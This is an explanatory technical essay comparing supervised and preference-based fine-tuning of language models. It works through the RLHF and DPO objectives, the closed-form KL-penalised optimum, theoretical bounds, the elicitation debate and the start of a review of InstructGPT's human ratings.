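# What preference-based fine-tuning changes in language models beyond supervised fine-tuning

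## Supervised and preference-based fine-tuning, and what would count as new behaviour

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, until it predicts that text well. The resulting model, called a pretrained or base model, can continue almost any passage but has no special tendency to answer questions. Given one question, it may continue with three more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a far smaller set of material chosen for that purpose.

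Fine-tuning usually comes in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers, or demonstrations, written by people or another model. Preference-based fine-tuning then trains it on judgments that one answer is better than another. The classic form of this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known example of both stages together is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022). Developers now have more methods to choose from. The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also covers rejection sampling, on-policy distillation and a family of "direct alignment" algorithms. Most of these methods still either show a model an answer or rank its answers.

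People disagree about whether any of the changes that preference-based fine-tuning makes after supervised fine-tuning count as new behaviour, but they often mean different things by "new". The training formulas help to distinguish these meanings.

### Training on demonstrations

Let $x$ stand for a prompt and $y$ for the demonstration that goes with it, a sequence of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The model has adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the $t$-th token of the demonstration after the prompt and all the earlier tokens. SFT adjusts $\theta$ to make the following loss small:

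$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the set of demonstrations $D_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, and the loss is their negative log-likelihood. A token to which the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the model most where the demonstration differs from what the model would have written.

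The formula includes only the demonstrated answer. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so raising the probability of this answer lowers the total for the rest, but the loss doesn't distinguish a good answer in other words from a bad one. Each token's contribution to the loss depends only on its probability, so a wrong date adds no more than an unexpected comma of the same probability. The formula also doesn't specify where the demonstrations come from, as Li and Liu (2026) rightly emphasise in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. The same loss can fit answers from human writers, from a stronger model, or from a search filtered by an automatic checker, and these carry very different information.

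### Training on comparisons

The preference stage normally starts from the supervised model. Developers sample two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater says which is better. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. In RLHF these pairs go into a reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, a network with its own weights $\phi$ that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, on which the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

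$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the reward model then amounts to making the observed choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

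Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. A high reward means that an answer was better than the alternatives, which may all have been poor.

The language model now trains to score well, at a price for straying:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

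Here $D$ is a set of prompts without answers. The model under training writes the answers $y$, which makes them on-policy data, whereas in SFT the answers come from an existing dataset. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the supervised model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the trained model writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is only accurate near the kind of answer it was fitted on, and without the penalty the language model can collapse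 onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution, which is the basis for most of the theory about what preference training can add.

There are several ways to pursue this objective. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in the early RLHF studies, the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO subtracts an auxiliary network's prediction from each score. PPO then makes an answer's tokens more probable if its score beat the prediction and less probable if it fell short. A clipping rule limits how far any one batch can move the probabilities. A popular successor, GRPO, drops the auxiliary network and compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*).

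Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the proposal of Rafailov and colleagues, removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. It trains on a fixed set of pairs and takes the score of an answer from the language model itself:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The score is positive if the model now finds the answer more probable than the reference model does, and negative if less. The loss is then

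$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $s_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. Each step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and pairs the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most weight. The pairs may come from a quite different model, so DPO data need not be on-policy.

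Best-of-N samples N answers from the supervised model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training of the language model. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used N = 16. The method takes a lot of compute, since every reply requires generating N answers, but it is a valuable control. It applies the raters' preferences without reinforcement learning, and so helps to separate the effect of the reward model from that of the optimisation.

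### One prompt through both stages

The illustrative customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues printed include the question "What is torsalplexity?", which contains an invented word and has only a question mark as its answer. Suppose a labeller writes "I don't know that word. Where did you see it?" as a demonstration. SFT raises the probability of "I" after the prompt, then of "don't" after "I", and so on to the end. The model receives the exact words of one answer that somebody thought good, but no information about how bad the alternatives are. The labeller also can't fit the demonstration to what this particular model knows, because the labeller has no idea what that is.

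In the preference stage, the supervised model produces two answers. One is "Torsalplexity is the degree to which a body twists around its long axis," and the other is "I'm not familiar with that word; it may be a misspelling." A rater prefers the second. That choice carries at most one bit of information, far less than a written answer, but it counts against a mistake the model actually makes, which no demonstration does.

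The choice does not show whether the admission was preferred because it was honest, shorter or modest-sounding. The reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of other comparisons, and what it learns to reward determines which other answers become more likely. If it learns to reward the phrase "I'm not familiar with", that phrase will raise the reward even on questions the language model could have answered well.

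Disagreement among people also affects training on demonstrations and training on comparisons differently. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe. If half the demonstrations repeat it, the supervised loss is lowest for a model that repeats it half the time. Training on comparisons can make the model give the correct answer much more often than the demonstrations do, provided that raters pick that answer more often than not. If the raters are also evenly split, the comparisons do not help.

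### Three meanings of new behaviour

In the weakest sense, a behaviour is new if the preference-trained model shows it more often than the supervised model does on the same prompts. To establish this, researchers need only describe the behaviour clearly and count how often each model shows it.

A stronger claim is that the behaviour is undemonstrated, meaning that none of the example answers contained it. Checking this requires access to the demonstrations and a decision about how finely to describe the behaviour. Almost every answer a model gives is undemonstrated if it is described word for word, but none is if the description is just "being helpful". Supervised models also generalise, and may already do things that no demonstration showed, so an undemonstrated behaviour can be attributed to preference training only if the supervised model lacks it or shows it much less.

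The strongest claim that a behaviour is new is that it was out of the pretrained model's reach. Most of the recent argument over this concerns a neighbouring method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer (a sum, a piece of code) and human preferences are not used. The concepts also apply to preference-based fine-tuning, though the findings may not. The standard measure is pass@k, which *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ sampled answers. If a base model produces a behaviour with probability $p$ per answer, the behaviour appears at least once in $k$ answers with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p = 1/1000$, a single answer will almost never show it, but a thousand answers have a 63% chance of showing it at least once. Whether the behaviour was within reach therefore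 depends on whether a thousand tries is a reasonable allowance.

Requiring that the base model give a new behaviour zero probability does not work as a test because, as Li and Liu point out, these models give some positive probability to practically any string of tokens, so practically no behaviour would count as new. They instead propose "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can produce within finite budgets for sampling, search and training. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, adds that finite sampling cannot distinguish zero probability from a very small one, and that the result depends on the decoding settings and the budget. Any claim that training created a capability should therefore include the number of samples behind it. Zhang and colleagues also use a looser test, in which they force the base model to begin with the trained model's most common opening word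 and then let it continue on its own. A behaviour that appears only with this help is within reach in a looser sense than one that appears in ordinary sampling.

Admitting ignorance can be new behaviour in one of the three senses but not in another. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a supervised model admits ignorance on 3 of 100 questions about non-existent words, and on 60 after preference training. The behaviour is newly frequent. It is also undemonstrated if none of the SFT demonstrations contained such admissions, but if 200 of them did, preference training has only amplified what the model learned weakly from SFT. Either way, the behaviour was probably never out of reach, since web text is full of people saying that they don't know, and a few dozen samples from the pretrained model would likely include an example.

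A more demanding version of the behaviour is that the model admits ignorance on the questions it would otherwise get wrong and answers the rest. Demonstrations can hardly contain this pattern except by accident, because their writers do not know which questions the model would get wrong, although developers could test the model first and write the examples to match. It is unclear whether the pretrained model can already produce this pattern, and pass@k is a poor way to find out. Qu warns that large sampling budgets produce accidental successes where the range of possible answers is small, and a model that says "I don't know" at random will sometimes say it in the right place. Admissions on answerable questions must therefore be counted as well. Qu's other measure, whether a model has the component skills separately even if it never combines them, is more promising here. A pretrained model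 might be able to write a fluent admission and, when tested on that skill alone, tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones, without ever using the second skill to trigger the first. Training that joined them would have built something new from existing skills, and I see no gain in reducing that to a yes or no.

All three meanings concern what a model writes and leave open what has changed inside the network. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, note that the same drop in an unwanted behaviour could mean that training removed a mechanism, added a competing one, or steered the model away from the states in which the mechanism operates. Counting outputs cannot show which of these happened.

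### What a fair comparison holds equal

Crediting a behaviour to preference training requires a staged comparison, which tests the same model after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. The supervised model tested should be the exact version from which preference training began, but studies can fail to meet this condition. If the supervised baseline had more passes over the demonstrations or a different mix of data, it differs from the final model in its supervised training as well as in its lack of preference training.

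Both models should answer the same prompts, and neither should have been trained on them. Including prompts unlike the training data helps. Kirk and colleagues, for example, trained summarisation models on Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles.

The amount of human data is the hardest condition to match, because the later stage always adds data to what the earlier one used. A gain might therefore come from the extra human effort rather than from the use of preferences. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) addresses this by fixing a total budget, counted in examples or in money, and dividing it between demonstrations and preference pairs. It never compares human data for one method with synthetic data for the other. The choice of unit matters because, with GPT-4o as annotator in February 2025, a demonstration cost about twice as much as a preference label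 ($0.0023 against $0.0011). Even "the same number of examples" is ambiguous. To match a single reinforcement learning run on mathematics, Hou and colleagues built supervised sets of roughly 10,000, 15,000, 39,000 and 138,000 answers, depending on whether they matched solvable prompts, all prompts, correct answers or all sampled answers. Li and Liu recommend a further control, supervised training on answers that the reward model or a checker has selected. If that reproduces the effect, the cause is the selection and not reinforcement learning.

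Answer length needs to be tracked because raters tend to reward longer answers and preference training can produce them, as *PRISM-X* (2026) reports for models tuned on user preferences. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), human raters chose the stronger of two answers 70.3% of the time, but only 43.7% of the time after the researchers regenerated the weaker answer to be longer. One remedy, used in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), is to include length as a term in the Bradley–Terry model that turns verdicts into scores. This can overcorrect because a longer answer sometimes contains more useful content, so it is safer to report both the raw and adjusted scores.

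Sampling settings can also affect the result. Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), lowering the temperature improved the DPO model's summaries and worsened the PPO model's, so which method a study favours could depend on the temperature it uses. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that next-token probabilities became more concentrated after each training stage, so outputs from different stages can differ in variety even at the same temperature, which is a reason to test several.

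Finally, the judges, whether people or models, should see both models' answers under the same instructions, without knowing which model wrote which. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a reasonable protocol, in which a judge model compares each pair twice with the order swapped, and a verdict that flips counts as a tie. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) goes further and gives identical answers to two different judge models, so that any disagreement must come from the judges. Model judges can also favour their own answers, a problem that *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) examines in medicine, so any model that supplied the demonstrations is a poor judge. The reward model from training is the worst choice, since preference training has optimised one of the models being compared against it.

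## What theory says preference training can add

The KL-penalised objective behind RLHF has an exact solution, a formula that gives the probability a perfectly trained model would assign to each answer, given a reward function and a reference model. This formula partly answers the question of what preference training can add to a supervised model. The rest of the answer depends on how real training departs from the formula, and on whether a model can learn anything from preference judgments that it can't learn from demonstrations.

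### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt, left out of the notation, the objective is to choose the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$$

The standard derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out step by step, adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

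$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Only the reward and the log-ratio differ from one answer to the next, so $\log\pi(y)$ equals $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. With the prompt restored, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

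where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A shorter proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) also shows that there is no other optimum. For any model $\pi$, the objective equals $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Training against a KL penalty therefore means moving towards one fixed target.

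Physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists had derived it by 2007. Language-model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or an automatic checker. Some findings about verifiable rewards therefore carry over to RLHF.

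Suppose a user asks a factual question, the reference model has three possible answers, and $\beta = 0.5$. The last column of the table shows what happens when we add a fourth, very rare answer.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | $\exp(r/\beta)$ | Optimum, three answers | Optimum, four answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.20 | 2 | 54.6 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Fluent falsehood | 0.50 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
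| "I don't know" | 0.30 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Rare answer | 0.000001 | 8 | 8,900,000 | – | 0.30 |

Multiplying the reference probability of each of the three answers by its exponential gives 10.9, 3.7 and 6.0. Dividing these by their sum, 20.6, gives the optimum. The falsehood drops from the most probable answer to the least probable. The probability of "I don't know" hardly changes, even though its reward is above the reference model's average of 1.35, because an answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is 1.51 here.

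The same rewards have a different effect when the model can't supply the true answer. If it can give only the falsehood or "I don't know", in the same proportions as before, the probability of "I don't know" rises from 0.375 to 0.62. A fixed scale of rewards can therefore increase admissions of ignorance mainly on questions the model can't answer, as long as the reward model correctly identifies the falsehood.

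A smaller $\beta$ makes the shift larger. At $\beta = 0.25$ the three probabilities become 0.80, 0.04 and 0.16. Two rounds of training at $\beta = 0.5$ give the same probabilities if the developers replace the reference model with the newly trained model after the first round.

### What "only reweighting" rules out

The formula is the source of the common claim that preference training only reweights what a model could already do. The claim is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to, because only answers with a reference probability of exactly zero must stay at zero, and practically no string starts there. Two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so preference training should not change the relative odds of two equally good phrasings. The range of rewards also limits the size of any change, and no answer's probability can grow by more than a factor of $\exp((r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta)$,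 which is 7.4 in the three-answer example.

When rewards span a wider range, the change can be very large. The fourth answer in the table goes from a probability of one in a million to 0.30, a 300,000-fold increase that a user comparing the model before and after training would call new behaviour. One in a million is not an unusual probability for a particular string. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 87%, the whole answer has a probability of about one in a million. Raising each token's probability to 98.8% raises the whole answer's to about 30%. A behaviour such as admitting ignorance can be worded in many ways, so it can be fairly common even when each wording is extremely rare.

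The formula also applies to each prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on one prompt therefore changes the answers to others, including prompts for which nobody expressed a preference. Describing preference training as "only reweighting" doesn't limit how much those other answers can change.

### Where real training departs from the optimum

The largest difference between the formula and practice is that the formula includes every possible answer, while reinforcement learning rewards only the answers the model samples. A training run that samples a thousand answers to the prompt in the table has a 0.1% chance of finding the rare one, and best-of-16 has almost no chance.

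Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that the need for so many samples is hard to avoid. They define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio, over all prompts and answers, between an answer's probability at the optimum and its probability under the reference model. In the four-answer example it is about 300,000. Up to constant factors, any algorithm that must learn by sampling from the model needs at least as many samples as the smaller of this coefficient and $\exp(R_{\max}/\beta)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof covers the worst case for a simplified class of models, roughly those in which only the last layer learns.

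Human judgments usually cost more than samples, and a good algorithm can reduce the number of judgments needed. Standard online methods collect rewards on whatever the model writes, so in the worst case they need as many rewards as samples. Foster and colleagues describe an algorithm that seeks out informative answers and needs far fewer rewards, though it still has to do the sampling. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) found that a practical method of deliberate exploration used an answer checker more efficiently than random sampling did for most combinations of model and task.

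Training also uses an imperfect reward, and the rare answer's score of 8 is suspicious. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it means that raters would prefer this answer to the true one 99.75% of the time. No reply to a plain factual question seems to deserve such a margin, so the reward model is probably scoring an unfamiliar kind of text wrongly. The optimum amplifies that error exponentially, just as it would a real preference.

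Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a bound on the damage. The learned and true rewards of a trained model differ, on average, by no more than the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, multiplied by a factor that grows as the language model moves away from that distribution. For a single prompt, and a reward model fitted on the reference model's answers, the factor is

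$$\mathcal{C} = \sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}}$$

This is 1.3 at the three-answer optimum but about 300 when the rare answer is included. In the second case, an error of only 0.01 would give a bound of 3, which guarantees nothing because Tang and colleagues scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The theory therefore guarantees the least about the reward where the optimum differs most from the reference model.

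Finally, practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimise approximations to the penalised objective. Many implementations clip the log-ratio inside the KL penalty to stop rare answers from destabilising training. The rare answer's log-ratio at the optimum is 12.6, and a clipping threshold of 10 would reduce it to 10 in the penalty. Tang and colleagues show that clipping reduces sampling noise but introduces a mismatch with the intended objective that more data cannot remove.

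### Arguments for an advantage over imitation

Nothing so far shows that preferences can do something that demonstrations can't. Given a large supply of answers drawn from $\pi^*$, SFT would also have $\pi^*$ as its optimum. Any advantage of preferences must therefore come from what people can provide or from what a model can learn from limited data.

One argument for preference training is that most prompts have many acceptable answers, but SFT penalises all except the demonstrated one, even phrasings that would have been easier for the model. Goldberg (2023) calls this argument intuitive but unconvincing, since supervised training works well in practice. The formulas suggest that the difference is one of data efficiency. Over a large and varied set of demonstrations, the supervised loss is lowest for a model that reproduces the variety, so the penalties on particular wordings average out.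 With few demonstrations they may not, and preference training has a small advantage because its optimum leaves the relative odds of equally good answers unchanged.

Negative examples make a stronger case. Demonstrations show only what to do, and Goldberg notes that a careless or hostile demonstrator can mislead a learner simply by leaving out the important examples. A learner that proposes its own answers and hears which are wrong can't be misled in this way, provided that the teacher is truthful. A thousand correct answers to factual questions, for instance, are consistent with the rule "answer when you know" and also with "always answer". Rejecting a single invented answer counts against the second rule. (Goldberg's main argument, that demonstrations can actively teach a model to invent, is a separate one.)

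This is a good reason to collect comparisons, but not necessarily to use reinforcement learning, because DPO also learns from rejected answers. Reinforcement learning can also only reward answers that the model samples. Goldberg points out that a model may never write "I don't know" on its own, and suggests using SFT to teach it some such answers first. On this account, demonstrations make a behaviour available and preferences teach the model when to use it.

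Another argument is that training on the model's own answers lets it practise continuing text that contains its own mistakes. SFT doesn't give it this practice, because the model always predicts the next token of text somebody else wrote. In the worst case, a single mistake during use leaves the model continuing unfamiliar text, and it never recovers. With a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each token, such a model will get an average of about 107 tokens wrong in a 500-token answer, compared with 0.5 if mistakes didn't affect later tokens.

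Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues doubt that this explains much for language models, since a model that can't delete a token has limited ways to recover from a mistake. That objection is weaker for models that reason at length, because they can write out a correction. But the original argument supports any training on on-policy data, including SFT on an expert's corrections to the model's answers.

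*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) also proves a result that separates the effect of using a model's own answers from the effect of judging them. It examines a variant of SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own sample as the rejected one, without anyone judging whether the sample was bad. With a linear loss, the expected update is exactly the SFT update. The term for the model's own samples averages to zero because the probabilities of all answers always sum to one. On-policy samples therefore add nothing to this method on average unless they come with new information about their quality.

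The last argument is that judging is easier than writing. A person who couldn't write a good poem or a clear legal summary may still recognise the better of two, so comparisons can train a model to produce better answers than its labellers could write. This works only as far as the raters can tell which answer is better, and checking a long technical answer for one subtle error can take as much skill as writing it. The argument is therefore strong for some tasks and weak for others, and no general theorem supports it.

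### Two routes to the same likelihood

A related argument is that models themselves may learn to judge answers more easily than they learn to write them. Swamy and colleagues offer this to explain why RLHF, which trains a reward model and then runs reinforcement learning online, usually gives better results than methods like DPO, which fit the language model directly to the same comparisons. In theory, the two approaches should often produce the same model.

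The reason follows from the optimum. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so the $Z$ term cancels and leaves the DPO score. Each language model thus corresponds to a reward function. Fitting the reward function to the comparisons is the same maximum-likelihood problem as fitting the language model to them.

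According to Swamy and colleagues, the two routes agree for any number of comparisons, however patchy, if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of reward functions and both routes find the exact optimum. When there is a reference model, the network must also be able to represent that optimum. The data-processing inequality, a more general principle from information theory, supports this conclusion. It implies that a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and the new answers it scores add no further human judgments.

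Their experiments contradict this tie. They trained Pythia models (a family of small open models) to summarise Reddit posts, using the same supervised starting point, comparisons and DPO optimiser for both routes. For the online route, they sampled 25 answers per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as judge, the online models' win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a model already trained with offline DPO.

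Several explanations did not fit the results. Adding prompts to nearly triple the training data barely changed the win rate, so extra samples did not help simply by making optimisation easier. Continuing online after DPO kept its advantage even with a narrow dataset, so the advantage did not come from reward models benefiting from a wider variety of data. Separate reward models did predict held-out preferences better than the scores implied by a language model, but the reason for this still needs explaining.

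Their preferred explanation is a gap between generation and verification. A good summary may be easier to recognise than to write, and neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. On this account, the reward model quickly learns a simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then searches only the language models that are optimal for some simple rule, while offline training searches all language models. The equivalence fails because real training tends to find simple functions, even when the reward model and the language model could in principle express the same ones. With unlimited data, the difference should disappear.

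This account predicts that online training should have no advantage where judging is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries, for which online training gained only about one percentage point. They also tried a reward based on ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one particular human summary, so a judge would need to know the same text as the writer. With this reward, online training had no advantage. An extra pass of offline training still raised the ROUGE-L score, so the models had not reached a ceiling.

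These tests are well designed, but they involve one task and small models, and cutting summaries to two words changes more than how hard they are to write. They also compare two uses of the same preference data, so they don't show whether preferences are better than demonstrations. Swamy and colleagues argue that similar reasoning applies to demonstrations, which can also be used to learn a reward function before training the language model. If so, some of the benefit people credit to preferences may come from learning a reward function first.

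### The case that fine-tuning only elicits

The opposing view is that pretraining supplies the behaviour and fine-tuning merely brings it out. The optimum partly supports this view, since every answer's final probability has its reference probability as a factor. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trace the view's recent form to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, according to which reinforcement learning only increases the frequency of correct answers that a base model already produces within $k$ tries.

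In 2025 Shao and colleagues reported that some Qwen models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, improved at mathematics after training on random rewards. Such rewards can't teach mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. Clay and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 mathematics prompts, but found little or no benefit with 10,000 prompts on general topics. The same training with 100 prompts cut a supervised OLMo 3 model's score on grade-school mathematics from 86% to about 32%. They think random rewards on a narrow set of prompts reinforce whatever answers the model already tends to give, which helps only if those answers tend to be right.

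Clay and colleagues also tested how much a model's starting point matters by rewarding four models for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it in 3.5% of samples before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B went from 0.48% to 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B only from 0.31% to 0.71%. Qwen3-8B, which had never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, still never did after training. When they first taught the quotation by SFT, all four models ended above 92%. These results are a small-scale example of the division of labour that Goldberg proposed.

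Those rewards were all-or-nothing. A graded reward for coming close to the quotation brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. On one competition mathematics problem, an all-or-nothing reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 3.9% correct to 10%, while partial credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92%. Clay and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour with negligible support in the base model. This slightly overstates the result, because a few hundred samples taken before training would probably have included either behaviour, and the partial credit relied on a known solution. When they first suppressed the correct answer to about 0%, even the graded reward failed to restore it, although the model earned more partial credit.

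The experiments do show that graded feedback makes rare behaviour far easier to learn. In RLHF, a reward model gives every answer a graded score, so preference training probably resembles the experiments with graded feedback more than those without it. Training will favour whatever answers the reward model scores highly, including those it overrates.

Even if the elicitation view is entirely correct, it does not settle what preferences add after SFT. It applies to demonstrations as much as to comparisons, and it concerns only whether a behavior is new in the strongest sense, meaning that the pretrained model could not produce it. In the worked example, the true answer already had a probability of 0.20, but most users would still have received a different answer.

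### A generalisation bound for RLHF

Users bring prompts that were not in the training set, and the optimum for one prompt doesn't determine how a trained network will answer another. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a guarantee for new prompts from the same source as the training prompts. They compare the trained model's average penalised reward over all prompts from that source with the best achievable average. The difference shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training prompts, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes roughly four times as many prompts.

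The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The proof assumes that training has access to the true reward for every answer, so it leaves out learning a reward model from human comparisons. It also assumes that this reward is a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the prompt and answer, and that the trained model has the exact form of the closed-form optimum with those same features. The most important assumption is "feature coverage", which requires the part of any new example's features that lies outside the directions seen in training to shrink at least as fast as $1/n$. This is close to assuming that new prompts contain nothing that training didn't cover.

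The bound is also a poor guide to actual training runs. For stochastic gradient ascent, the method closest to practice, the guarantee adds a term that shrinks as $T^{-1/8}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Matching the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate therefore takes about $n^4$ steps, or $10^{16}$ for 10,000 prompts. The supporting experiments are simulations with 24 or 32 features. Li and colleagues warn that a linear reward may not capture the risks that come with more complex human preferences.

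The bound by Tang and colleagues drops the assumption of a known, linear reward, but it includes the reward-error term, which more prompts don't reduce. They also find that, for a fixed total number of sampled answers, sampling one answer each for many prompts is better than sampling several answers for a few.

Li and colleagues present their result as theoretical evidence for the generalisation that people observe after RLHF. The result shows that such generalisation is possible under favourable conditions, but it does not compare RLHF with SFT, which has guarantees with the same $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate under similar conditions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether preference training generalises better than imitation, especially on prompts from a different source than the training data.

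## Human ratings at each training stage: the InstructGPT study

In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT study, people rated the same family of language models before fine-tuning, after training on demonstrations, and after further training on comparisons. The models are long obsolete, but the ratings are still useful because they separate the effects of the two training stages, and because preference training improved one measure of truthfulness but worsened another.

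### How OpenAI trained and rated the models

Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 pretrained model, in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. They screened candidates on how well they spotted sensitive content, how closely their rankings of answers matched the researchers' own, and how well they answered delicate prompts themselves. The same contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked answers for the reward model and did the main ratings of the finished models.

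The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. For the reward model, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Most of these answers came from supervised models and some from earlier PPO models. The PPO stage used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels, since the reward model scored the answers.

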